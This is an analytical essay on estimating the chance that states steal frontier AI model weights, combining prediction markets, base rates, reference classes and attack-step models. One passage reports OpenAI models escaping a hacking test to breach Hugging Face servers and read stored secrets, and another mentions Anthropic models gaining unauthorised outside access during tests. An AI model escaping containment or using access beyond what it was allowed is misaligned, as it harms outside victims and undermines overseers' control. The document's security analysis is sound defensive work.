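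An older Metaculus question, *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), counted a leak or hack of OPT-175B, a Meta language model, only if the weights became public within a period of about eight months. It resolved no, but it would also have resolved no if a spy had copied the weights and kept them secret.

| Question | What has to happen | Forecasters or traders | Date of figure | Probability |
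|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, any frontier lab | Theft or leak before 2030 | 6 | 28 December 2024 | 65% |
| Manifold, four named labs | A lab discloses theft by cyberattack before 2027 | 36 | 9 May 2026 | 41% |
| Manifold, Russia | Public attribution to a Russian actor before 2030 | 3 | 16 December 2025 | 50% |
| Metaculus, Hugging Face | Confirmation before 2027 that OpenAI weights left | 14 | 9 September 2026 | 7% |
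| Metaculus, OPT-175B | Public release by leak or hack by 2023 | 57 | Final figure | 1% (resolved no) |

These figures change, so anyone citing one should check its current value. Most deserve little weight anyway. The 65% came from six people. The 50% for Russia came from three traders and 107 units of play money. New Manifold questions also usually start at 50%, so that figure may reflect hardly any opinion.

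The market on the four labs had more traders, but a single bet of 78 units of play money moved its price from 43.3% to 39.6%. The trader who placed that bet estimated the true chance at 18%. Another trader, who bet against the event when the price was about 54%, estimated the chance at 25% and thought the market reflected "vibes about AI threat narratives". Both accounts appear to be automated. In a deep market with real money, traders that confident could profit by pushing the price towards their estimates. Here the price stayed well above both estimates, so it is poor evidence of what informed people believe.

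### Converting between periods

The questions cover different lengths of time, so their probabilities are not directly comparable. If the chance of an event is p in each period and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one event in k periods is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Conversely, if the chance over all k periods is P, the chance in one period is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/k). At a constant rate, a 65% chance over five years becomes 1 − 0.35^(1/5), or about 19% a year. Dividing 65% by five would give 13%, which is too low because a five-year period with thefts in more than one year counts only once toward the 65%.

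The same conversion shows that the public forecasts conflict. On 9 May 2026 the market on the four labs had 237 days to run, and 41% over 237 days equals about 56% a year. That is almost three times the forecast yearly chance of any theft or leak at any frontier lab, though a disclosed cyber theft at one of four labs is a narrower event and should be less likely. The two figures are sixteen months apart and the threat may have grown in that time, but thin markets are a simpler explanation.

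A forecast with a fixed deadline should also shrink as the deadline approaches, even if nobody learns anything new about the labs' security. If no lab had made a qualifying disclosure by 5 December 2026, the constant rate behind the 41% would imply only about a 6% chance of one in the rest of the year. A manager who still quoted the May figure then would overstate the chance roughly sevenfold.

A constant rate is often a bad assumption for weight theft, since models become more valuable and both attackers and defenders improve. A constant 19% a year gives about a 65% chance of theft over five years, but so do yearly chances of 8%, 12%, 18%, 24% and 31%. If the chances rise that way, a lab making a decision in the first year needs the 8%, and assuming a constant rate would give it 19%. It is better to ask forecasters about each year separately when the answer could change a decision.

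A lab also has to convert a forecast for a group of labs into one for itself before using it. If five labs were equally exposed and the thefts were independent, 19% a year for the group would mean about 4% a year for each. That 4% includes leaks and thefts by criminals, so the chance of theft by a state would be lower. The 65% forecast is therefore compatible with a fairly modest yearly risk at a particular lab.

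### The AI 2027 security forecast

AI 2027 is a detailed scenario of how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to it, forecasts security levels at the leading American and Chinese developers. It adapts RAND's scale into "weights security levels". A lab reaches a given level if it has a 95% chance of stopping an operation of the matching capacity from stealing frontier weights in under two months.

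That definition is more precise than RAND's "likely thwart", and forecasters can use it in calculations. But it describes one attempt, so a yearly figure still depends on how many attempts a state makes. The two-month limit excludes slower thefts, such as a three-month transfer at one megabit per second, so a lab could meet the definition without being able to stop them.

Dean expected the leading American lab to progress as follows:

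| Date | Expected level | Finer estimate |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 | 2.2 |
| December 2025 | 2 | 2.7 |
| December 2026 | 3 | 3.3 |
| April 2027 | 3 | 3.8 |
| August 2027 | 4 | 4.3 |
| December 2027 | 5 | 5.0 |

Dean's forecast for December 2026 has held up well so far. Reviews reported that month put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches amid AI security warnings*. Dean made his forecast twenty months ahead and was at most slightly too optimistic, though his definition differs from RAND's and the reviewers' ratings are disputed. He expected the risk from insiders to hold the labs back, because he assumed that about 1,000 employees at a leading company worked with the weights. He thought the main task in reaching level 3 was to restrict the high-bandwidth connections out of data centres.

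The rest of the timetable depends on a theft. In the scenario, China steals the leading American lab's best model in early 2027, the US government finds out within a month, and the shock helps bring about a government-backed effort that reaches level 5 by December. Dean gave no probability for the theft. A scenario describes one possible path, and its author has to choose a date for each event. Yet one trader on the four-lab market cited the early 2027 date as a reason to bet against a theft in 2026. A forecaster who thinks early 2027 is the most likely time for a theft can still consider one in 2026 quite possible.

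Dean drew partly on anonymous polls of security professionals. At a workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, 27 of 30 participants responded to the statement that a state would "most likely" steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. Twenty-one (78%) agreed, four were neutral and two disagreed. The 78% is not an estimate of the probability of theft, since all 27 could have agreed if each had put the chance at 55%. The poll does suggest that most of the group thought such a theft, whether or not it became public, was more likely than not. But people who attend a workshop on AI security are probably more worried than security professionals in general.

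Seventeen of the same group of 27 agreed that no company would reach SL5 without both government help and a legal requirement or strong incentive. Fifteen disagreed that the government could get an entire frontier project to SL5 in under six months, even with a budget above $100 billion. These answers support the view that SL5 is hard to reach, but they don't show when a lab might reach it.

A smaller poll in January 2025 did ask for probabilities. Its ten participants gave a 46.9% chance that, if a state stole American frontier weights in 2027, the US government would learn of it within a month. Published estimates of detection are rare, and this is the only public figure here that separates detection from theft. It doesn't cover disclosure, and a government that knows about a theft may not tell the lab, let alone the public. Dean adjusted the figure "up slightly" and wrote a story in which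 the government finds out in time. That is reasonable for a story, but a lab that planned on finding out within a month would be relying on roughly even odds.

The participants also gave a 51% chance that a US government project with 200 top researchers would contain at least one spy or coerced person, even if the project selected people to avoid this. The period formula also works for people, with k as the number of researchers, and gives a chance of about 0.36% per person. That is close to the 0.5% of employees that Dean assumed were leaking secrets from the leading lab in 2024. The group gave a 41.5% chance that the Stargate computing cluster, or one of similar size, would meet SL5 before 2028. Dean also raised that estimate, because AI and government involvement advance faster in the scenario than the participants had assumed. The group had only ten people, so one or two different guests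 could have moved any of these averages by several points.

### A question a lab could use

A lab can ask about theft directly because it has logs and staff that outsiders lack. For 2027, it could ask, "Will a foreign state obtain a usable copy of the weights of one of our restricted models between 1 January and 31 December 2027?" The dates and thresholds below are illustrations.

| Term | Rule |
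|---|---|
| Model | Any model on the lab's restricted list when the copying takes place, released or not, including checkpoints from the last third of planned training |
| Attacker | A foreign government agency, or a person or company acting for one. If a criminal steals the weights and sells them to a state, the sale counts as the state obtaining them |
| Theft | Enough of the weights reach a machine that the lab has not approved to run the model at close to its original performance. Compressed copies count. Distillation, account misuse and stolen code do not |
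| Period | The state must have the copy by 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2027. Discovery can come later |
| Evidence | Transfer logs, forensic findings, government intelligence or a matching copy found elsewhere. No public disclosure is necessary, and a hacker's claim is not enough alone |
| Standard | The judges consider it at least 80% likely that a state obtained a usable copy within the period |
| Judges | One member of the lab's security staff and two outside investigators, all with access to the evidence. The majority decides |
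| Rulings | A provisional ruling on 31 March 2028 and a final one on 31 December 2029. Each is either "theft found" or "no theft found" |

Most of the judges are outsiders because the security team would otherwise be judging its own failure. Access to government intelligence may be the hardest condition to meet. Mehta reports that Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, argues AI companies would benefit from classified threat assessments. Without government intelligence, the judges could miss a theft the government already knew about.

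The judges' final ruling can still be wrong, since a theft may leave no evidence. The lab should therefore ask each forecaster for the chance of theft and the chance that the judges would find a theft if one happened. Someone who answers 10% and 60% is predicting a 6% chance of a "theft found" ruling, leaving aside false alarms. The lab can score the 6% against the ruling, but it should use the 10% in its decisions because an undetected theft also does harm.

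To compare two security plans, the lab can ask the question once for each plan, under the same rules. Under plan A, the lab keeps its present defences through 2027. Under plan B, it has its most capable models on a sealed network by 1 January and keeps them there all year. The question should describe both plans in enough detail that an engineer could tell whether the lab followed each one. If the network is six months late, the lab has followed neither plan and should void both forecasts.

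Forecasters should also imagine that a coin toss chose the plan, so that they don't treat the choice of plan B as a sign that the lab has learned of an attack. The lab will carry out only one plan, so it can never directly score the forecast for the other.

The two-number answer matters even more here, because a security plan can change how likely a theft is to be detected as well as how likely it is to happen. Suppose forecasters give a 12% chance of theft under plan A and 7% under plan B, and expect the judges to find half of the thefts under plan A but 80% under plan B. The chances of a "theft found" ruling are then 6% and 5.6%. A lab that asked only about the ruling would see almost no benefit from plan B, even though it prevents about two-fifths of the thefts.

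## Estimating from past cases

The simplest way to estimate the chance of theft is to count past thefts and divide by the number of years in which one could have happened. For frontier models, the public count is zero. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft from a frontier lab since then, but an incident at a smaller company came close.

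### The closest cases

Fireworks AI runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. In October 2026 intruders got into some customers' accounts, and for a limited number of them the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). 林's *警惕AI資安風險* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the models as incomplete weights. Investigators blamed a financially motivated criminal group (Greig, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, 2026).

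The count stays at zero because the Fireworks intrusion was not a state stealing a frontier lab's finished model. Including it would also mean including all the years in which Fireworks and similar hosting companies were exposed. The case is more useful as evidence about detection. Fireworks discovered the intrusion on 6 October and, according to 林, at first found no sign that anyone had accessed customers' models or datasets. It corrected that finding nearly five weeks later. A lab's early assurance that its weights are safe is therefore weak evidence that they are.

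Two older cases involved secrets other than weights. The hacker who breached OpenAI's internal forum in 2023 took details of the company's technology, but did not reach the systems where it builds its models. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, started copying confidential files about AI chips and data centres in May 2022, and the company found out around the end of 2023. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January 2026. His case is good evidence that an insider at a frontier lab can take secrets for more than a year without anyone noticing, but weaker evidence that an insider could do the same with weights, because documents are much smaller and easier to move.

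In April 2026, the contractors used Claude Mythos Preview without authorisation, though they did not steal its weights. The incident shows that a lab has to trust its suppliers' staff as well as its own, and that it may need an outside tip to discover a problem.

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system, but OpenAI took ten days to tell the company that the system was its own, according to James's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* (2026). No state was involved, and nobody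 has confirmed that any weights were taken. The incident is evidence that AI can carry out a serious intrusion by itself, which should let states attempt more intrusions. It also shows that a victim can detect an intrusion without knowing who is behind it.

The distillation campaigns are evidence of a motive to steal weights. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said China-based companies were distilling American frontier models. The agencies named six firms and said the targets included Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). These firms evidently want the models' capabilities and will take them without permission. The campaigns also make it slightly less likely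 that the same firms already had the weights, because they would have had less need to query the models if they did. But an intelligence service that had stolen the weights might not have shared them.

### Thefts from comparable targets

No state is known to have stolen frontier weights, so forecasters can look at how often states have stolen other valuable secrets. The table gives rough rates for four reference classes. Some of the exposure figures are guesses, explained below.

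| Reference class | Known successes | Exposure | Rate per year | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US weapons designs | About 24 systems by 2013 | 90 programmes for 10 years | 2.7% | About two years until the public heard of the F-35 theft |
| State intrusions at Google and Microsoft | 4 | 2 companies for 16 years | 12.5% | From about a month to most of a year |
| Manhattan Project | 1 | 1 project for 3 years | 33% | About five years for one spy, and over 70 until the public heard of another |
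| Partly restricted models | 2 | 3 models for 1 year | 67% | Days |

Weapons designs resemble model weights in being expensive, digital and useful to a rival state. The intellectual property of the F-35 fighter cost the US more than $50 billion, and China stole many of the plans, according to *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a February 2024 talk by Jeffrey, head of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI misuse. The attackers started with less secure companies in the supply chain. The count of 24 comes from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, which in 2013 listed more than two dozen systems whose designs intruders had reached. The Pentagon had roughly 90 major weapons programmes at the time, though not every system on the list was one of them. The ten-year period is a guess. The rate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

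Large technology companies are more like frontier labs, and Google runs one. Google had a known intrusion in 2009, and Microsoft had three, in 2020, in mid-2023 and in the winter of 2023–24, when the intruders targeted email. Bengio and colleagues mention the infiltration of Microsoft's email in their discussion of weight theft. But Google and Microsoft are in this class because their breaches are famous. If the forecaster added three similar companies with no publicly known intrusion, the rate would be 4 in 80 company-years, or 5%.

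The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, is the closest precedent for a secret that a rival state wanted above almost any other. The Soviet Union had at least four spies at the project's Los Alamos laboratory, and three years after the war the US authorities had identified none of them. One of the four, Klaus Fuchs, confessed in 1950, and the role of another, Oscar Seborer, became public only in 2019. The 33% rate deserves little weight because it comes from a single project that people remember because the spies succeeded.

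Counting people instead of projects makes better use of this case. Four spies among several thousand staff is about one in a thousand. At that rate, a lab with 1,000 people working with its weights would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of employing at least one spy, though the spy would still have to get a very large file out of the building.

The makers of the restricted models gave the weights to selected outsiders. Meta's LLaMA appeared online about a week after its release to researchers in early 2023. In January 2024, an employee of a Mistral customer leaked one of Mistral's models. OPT-175B, which Meta also shared with researchers, did not leak during the eight months that the Metaculus question covered. The leaks were discovered within days because many people had the files legitimately and the leakers wanted others to see them. A lab should take the 67% seriously if it plans to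 give copies to outsiders, but the figure is of little use for estimating the risk of theft by a spy who wants to keep the copy secret.

### What zero thefts can show

The labs' own record is also evidence, though it is short. Suppose four labs have each had models worth stealing for three years. That gives 12 lab-years, each being one lab observed for one year. With no known theft, the observed rate is 0/12. Taken literally, a rate of zero would mean that theft could never happen.

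Statisticians avoid this by starting with a prior, which is a spread of belief over the possible rates before anyone looks at the record. A common choice when there is little other information is the Jeffreys prior. If thefts are independent and occur at a steady rate, this prior in effect adds half a theft to the count, so the mean estimate is 0.5/12, or about 4% a year. Another standard prior treats every rate as equally plausible and adds a whole theft, which doubles the estimate to 1/12, or about 8% a year.

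The "rule of three" gives an upper bound without using a prior. If thefts occur at a rate of r per lab-year, the chance of seeing none in 12 lab-years is e^(−12r). This chance falls to 5% when 12r is about 3, so the upper bound on r is 3/12, or 25% a year. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no thefts would be less than 5%. This doesn't mean a forecaster can be 95% sure that the rate is below 25%, because the rule ignores which rates were plausible beforehand. A forecaster who starts from the Jeffreys prior can be 95% sure that the rate is below 16%.

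These figures are average numbers of thefts per year, and a lab's weights could be stolen more than once in a year. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − e^(−r), where r is the average number per year. A rate of 25% gives a 22% chance, but at 4% the rate and the chance are almost the same.

### Correcting for hidden thefts

This calculation assumes that the public would know about every theft. Suppose instead that any theft in those 12 lab-years had only a 30% chance of being public knowledge by now. Seeing no thefts is then as informative as seeing none in 12 × 0.3 = 3.6 lab-years in which every theft would have become public. The Jeffreys mean becomes 0.5/3.6, or about 14% a year, and the upper bound becomes 3/3.6, or about 83%.

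The 30% can be an average across years, since older thefts have had more time to become known. If the chance that a theft is known is 50% for thefts in the first year, 30% in the second and 10% in the third, four labs have 4 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 3.6 effective lab-years, as before. The next table uses different averages.

| Share of thefts known by now | Effective lab-years | Jeffreys mean rate | Upper bound on rate | Chance of at least one theft a year at the upper bound |
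|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 | 4% | 25% | 22% |
| 60% | 7.2 | 7% | 42% | 34% |
| 30% | 3.6 | 14% | 83% | 57% |
| 10% | 1.2 | 42% | 250% | 92% |

The last row shows a weakness of the method. Learning that the public hears of only 10% of thefts leaves a forecaster with less evidence, and shouldn't make them confident that theft is common. The mean rises to 42% because the Jeffreys prior gives some probability to extremely high rates, and 1.2 lab-years are too few to rule them out. When detection is this poor, the forecaster needs a more informative prior, which the reference classes can help supply.

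Nobody has measured the right percentage for weight theft. The discovery times in the first table make detection look faster than it is because they leave out thefts that nobody has discovered. Jeffrey points out that most targets in leaked NSA records have never appeared in public disclosures. That supports using a low percentage, but it doesn't show how often spies have gone after AI labs.

Under the same assumptions, with a 30% chance of discovery and the Jeffreys prior, there is about a 45% chance (1 − √0.3) that at least one of the four labs has already had its weights stolen without the public knowing. Jeffrey, who used to work on security at Anthropic, said in 2024 that he expected this had already happened. If he meant a chance above 50%, and the labs had four lab-years of exposure by then, this implies a rate of at least 17% a year. That is close to the 14% above, though he based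 his view on the labs' weak defences and the abilities of top state hackers.

A lab can make a better forecast than the public can because it has its own logs. Suppose it thinks it would have discovered 60% of thefts from its own systems over three years, and that 30% of thefts from the other three labs would be public. The effective exposure is 3 × 0.6 + 9 × 0.3 = 4.5 lab-years, and the mean falls from 14% to 11%. A lab that has never tested whether it can detect a slow copy of its weights has little basis for claiming the 60%.

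### Why past rates can mislead

Reference classes built from known cases can be biased in both directions. The rate will be too low if they miss successful intrusions that never became known, and too high if they omit companies that nobody breached. Suppose that only 30% of state intrusions at Google and Microsoft became known. The true number would be about 13 instead of 4, and the rate 42% instead of 12.5%. But an intruder who reads a company's email has not necessarily reached anything guarded as closely as model weights. If a third of the intrusions reached something that well guarded, the rate would fall to 14%. Both adjustments are guesses, but making only one would badly skew the estimate.

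Attackers' interest grows with the value of the models, so the early lab-years are weaker evidence about 2027. Suppose attackers tried a quarter as hard in the first of the three years as in the last, and half as hard in the second. Weighting each year by both effort and detection gives 4 × (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1), or 1.5 effective lab-years at the latest level of threat. The 12 lab-years without a known theft then provide about as much evidence as watching one lab closely for eighteen months.

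Defences change too. Jeffrey recalls that Anthropic's security team was two part-time people in 2022, and it had grown to a few dozen by early 2024. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes the changes the company made within a month, after several of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Years without a known theft should count for more as evidence of safety when defences were weaker, because the weights were easier to steal.

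It is hard to say which trend has been stronger, but the security ratings suggest that attackers have gained. In early 2024 Jeffrey guessed that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. If that guess and the December 2026 ratings of about SL3 are both right, the labs' defences have improved by less than one level in almost three years, while their models have become far more useful to a state. A forecaster should therefore be reluctant to lower the estimate just because another year has passed without a known theft.

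### How the reference class moves the answer

A forecaster can use the rate from a reference class as the prior, instead of the Jeffreys prior, and then update it on the labs' own record. The forecaster first decides how many lab-years of direct evidence the class is worth. If it is worth 5, the combined rate is (5 × class rate + known thefts) / (5 + effective lab-years). With no known thefts and 3.6 effective lab-years, the 12.5% for Google and Microsoft becomes 0.625/8.6, or about 7%. Here are the results for each class, with the weight of 5 as an illustration:

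| Reference class | Rate in the class | Rate after the labs' record |
|---|---|---|
| US weapons designs | 2.7% | 2% |
| Five large technology companies | 5% | 3% |
| Google and Microsoft | 12.5% | 7% |
| Google and Microsoft, adjusted for hidden and shallow intrusions | 14% | 8% |
| Manhattan Project | 33% | 19% |
| Partly restricted models | 67% | 39% |

The choice of reference class changes the estimate by a factor of more than twenty, far more than the choice between textbook priors does. The weight given to the class matters less, but giving Google and Microsoft a weight of 20 lab-years instead of 5 would still raise the forecaster's unadjusted result from 7% to 11%. With this method, a lower detection rate moves the estimate back towards the rate in the reference class, so the method can't produce an estimate close to the 42% in the earlier table unless the class itself has a rate that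 high.

For theft by a state, forecasters can drop the restricted models and keep the Manhattan Project mainly as a warning about insiders. The technology companies should get the most weight, because they face the same intelligence services as the labs and use similar systems. Estimates based on them range from about 3% to 8% a year. If the labs' record counts as only 1.5 lab-years, as in the calculation that allowed for attackers' growing interest, the adjusted figure for Google and Microsoft rises from 8% to 11%.

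These estimates are sensitive to a single confirmed theft, which would raise the unadjusted Google and Microsoft figure from 7% to 19%. The forecaster should therefore decide in advance what counts as a confirmed theft, so that a case like Fireworks doesn't lead to an argument about definitions when the lab needs a new estimate.

The lab would break even on the $40 million sealed network it is considering if the yearly chance of theft by a state were 8%. Past cases support estimates above and below that, from about 3% to 11%. These cases mostly reflect other organisations' defences, so the lab has to examine its own to narrow the range.

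## Estimating from the steps of an attack

A lab can estimate how likely its defences are to fail by breaking a theft into steps, assigning a probability to each step and multiplying them. Forecasters call this decomposition. Four steps are enough to start with: a state tries to steal the weights, gets into the lab's systems, reaches the weights, and removes them before anyone stops it. An engineer who can't estimate the overall chance of theft may still know how often intruders who get in go on to reach a protected server, because labs hire testers to attempt this.

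As an invented example, suppose the chance of an attempt this year is 0.8, the chance that it gains entry is 0.6, the chance of then reaching the weights is 0.4, and the chance of then removing them is 0.3. The chance of theft by this route is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3, or about 6%.

The calculation only works if each estimate assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose the attacker is equally likely to be a strong team, which passes the three barriers with chances of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, or a weak one, with chances of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The averages are still 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, but the chance of theft is about 16%, because a team that gets past the first barrier is probably the strong one. An engineer estimating the second barrier should therefore assume the attacker has already passed the first, which in this example raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.55.

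### Several routes

A state can also go through an employee or a supplier. If there are three routes, each with a 5.76% chance of success, and they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − 0.0576)³, or about 16%. If all three succeed or fail together, which could happen if every route ended at the same alarm, watched by the same people, the chance is still about 6%. The $40 million sealed network breaks even at 8%, so whether to build it could depend on how closely the routes are linked.

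The exact inputs matter much less. Raising the chance of removal from 0.30 to 0.32 moves the result for one route from 5.8% to 6.1%. A team debating the second decimal would do better to list what its routes have in common, such as a login system, a cloud provider or a security team that works only during the day. If the team thinks there is an even chance that one shared weakness makes all three routes succeed or fail together, the combined estimate is about 11%.

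### What a control changes

Adding a control to the model means deciding which step it affects. Suppose a lab limits outgoing data to 10 GB a day and its weights take up 2 TB. Removing the whole file then takes 200 days, compared with about two days at 100 megabits per second. The limit does nothing to stop an intruder getting in or reaching the weights. It gives the lab more time to notice the transfer, so its value depends on how good the lab is at noticing:

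| Daily chance of noticing the transfer | Chance of removal | Chance of theft by this route |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on outgoing data | 0.30 | 5.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.25 | 4.7% |
| 0.5% | 0.11 | 2.1% |
| 2% | 0.005 | 0.1% |

A lab that sets the limit without the monitoring gets little of the benefit, because the limit then only delays the theft. The delay has some value, since a stolen model is worth less after 200 days. The limit also has no effect on someone who carries the weights out on a drive. If it cuts the probability of theft by one of three independent routes to 2.1% and leaves the other two unchanged, the total probability falls only from 16% to 13%.

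### RAND's ratings of 38 routes

A model like this can't include a route nobody thought of. RAND's list of 38 routes is a useful check for omissions. Its nine categories range from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers and military seizure. RAND also scored each route's feasibility from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for each of its five classes of attacker.

The scores came from experts RAND interviewed, including six national security officials and two insider-threat specialists. The experts gave initial estimates, commented on RAND's draft scores and then discussed them at workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the routes, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes each result as a rough "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average. RAND also overruled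 experts who called a route infeasible when there were known cases of it.

A score roughly represents the likelihood that one operation by the most capable attacker in its class could carry out the attack against an average technology company with basic defences. The attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. A forecaster therefore can't read a 3 as a 60% chance of theft or multiply the scores together. The scores are also too high for frontier labs, which are better defended than the company RAND had in mind. On the other hand, RAND expects capable states to have methods that security experts don't know about.

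The scores don't measure how often attackers use a route, so forecasters need another source for the number of attempts. RAND found that experts disagreed about frequency even more than about feasibility.

Eight of the routes are probably infeasible for amateurs, professionals and crime syndicates but feasible for states, so only a model of state theft needs to include them. The experts agreed least about the inputs that matter most to such a model. They agreed much less about the two most capable classes of attacker than about the other three. Their answers also varied widely on physical access, suppliers and human spies, though they largely agreed about ordinary hacking.

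### SaferAI's method

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, gives a more elaborate, six-step method for estimating the harm people might do with AI. A lab could adapt these steps to theft.

The analysts first chose scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a type of attack. For cyberattacks there were 560 possible combinations, so they kept only those that were realistic, had happened before or seemed likely to change with AI. They then modeled each scenario using four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. Multiplying the four gives the expected damage per year.

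The model uses a Bayesian network to estimate the chance of success. This is a diagram of linked probabilities, each of which depends on those that lead into it. When an attacker needs every step, the model multiplies the probabilities. When any one of several methods is enough and the attacker can try them all, it calculates the chance that at least one works. For example, two independent methods with chances of 0.4 and 0.33 give a 0.6 chance of entry. If trying one method rules out the other, perhaps because a failure would alert the lab, an attacker who picks the better one has only a 0.4 chance.

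The third step is to estimate a baseline without AI from past incidents and have an outside expert review it. To test whether this review worked, Murray and colleagues sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, though the result comes from only one reviewer.

Next, the analysts choose benchmarks, which are standard tests of what an AI model can do, to indicate how much AI would help an attacker. Experts then estimate each quantity for an attacker whose AI can solve benchmark problems up to a given difficulty. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. Because one scenario takes experts up to a month of part-time work, the analysts also ask a language model to answer as five different security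 specialists.

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each quantity from an expert's range and calculates the result, producing a spread of results. In the four-step example, if each input could be 0.1 higher or lower, the chance of theft could be between 2% and 13%. The extremes are unlikely if the errors are unrelated, but an expert who is too pessimistic about one step may be too pessimistic about all of them. The simulation accounts for this by drawing all the values in a run from the same expert.

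### Results for cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In seven of them, the AI of October 2025 raised the expected damage above the baseline. The reason varied by scenario. AI sometimes brought in more attackers and sometimes made each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging.

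Espionage by a top state is the scenario closest to weight theft, and it was one of the two in which AI appeared to lower the risk. This is weak evidence that AI makes spying harder. The estimates came from the language model, and its rationale was that AI tools would cause friction and might mislead skilled operators. Its ranges were also narrower and less lopsided than the baseline ranges, which lowered the average. The AI being assessed could solve just over half of one benchmark and an eighth of the other, and attackers have since had much better models.

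Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, and nine of the 43 invited agreed to take part. The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average. Its estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage were as much as 70% lower, and the estimates of the total increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The experts also disagreed with one another most about these three quantities. A forecast of weight theft has the same weakness, because the number of serious attempts on a lab is among the hardest things to know.

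Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published them so that experts could see where they disagreed.

### Adapting the method to weight theft

A lab using the method would have to replace the target, since the espionage scenario covers defence contractors, government facilities and communications networks. It would also have to estimate the chance of at least one theft rather than expected damage, because a second theft of the same weights adds much less harm than the first.

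The baseline without AI is less useful for theft in 2027, when both attackers and defenders will have AI. A lab could instead start from its present defences and estimate how the next generation of models would change each step. Hacking benchmarks may help estimate the steps that exploit software flaws, but they are weak evidence of whether a spy can recruit an engineer. SaferAI used hacking benchmarks for steps that involve manipulating people because it had no suitable benchmark for them.

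For simplicity, SaferAI also gave no probability to attack paths missing from its models. That is risky when estimating the chance of theft by a state. Adding a 2% chance of theft by a missing path raises the 5.8% example to 7.6%, nearly enough to justify the sealed network.

A lab doesn't need this much detail for every decision. Many companies use a simpler method called FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), which multiplies how often a loss occurs by how much it costs. Analysts can split the frequency of loss into how often attackers act and how often they succeed. They can then split how often attackers act into how often they come into contact with the target and how likely they are to act when they do. According to The Open Group's *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* (2020), analysts need to estimate contact and action separately only if a control would change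 them or a decision-maker asks.

This is a good rule for weight theft too. To judge the limit on outgoing data, a lab needs to estimate only the total chance of theft by that route and how the limit would affect removal of the weights. Adding steps can make an estimate worse, because experts estimating different steps may picture different attacks. FAIR's way of counting costs fits weight theft less well. It measures losses to the company, including fines and lawsuits, so a lab would have to add the harm that a stolen model could do to everyone else.

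### Attackers who choose after looking

All these methods estimate how likely an attack is, how likely it is to succeed and how much harm it would do, which security analysts often call threat, vulnerability and consequence. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that multiplying them can be a poor guide to where to spend money on counterterrorism. The US National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) reached a similar conclusion. An intelligent attacker looks for targets that are both weak and valuable, so improving the defences changes the threat, and the three terms have to be estimated together.

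Suppose there is an 80% chance that a state makes one attempt this year, and that it picks the route most likely to work. The network route would succeed 10% of the time, a recruited employee 7% and a supplier 5%, so the chance of theft is 8%. The lab then cuts the network route's success rate to 2%. A forecaster who assumes that the state will still use the network gets 1.6%. If the state instead recruits an employee, the chance is 5.6%. If it decides that a 7% chance of success isn't worth the risk of exposure and gives up, the chance is zero. The National Research Council pointed out that a defence looks better than it is when a forecast ignores attackers switching routes, and worse than it is when the forecast ignores deterrence.

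If attackers switch routes, that could also change the decision about the sealed network. The break-even chance of theft was 8% if the network halved the risk. If switching meant the network prevented only 30% of thefts, the break-even chance would rise to about 13%, which is above the 3% to 11% range from past cases.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the multiplication in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They considered expected harm a useful first approximation, and argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, whether the danger is a terrorist or an earthquake. On this view, an expert can assign a probability to an attacker's choice just as they can to a mechanical failure.

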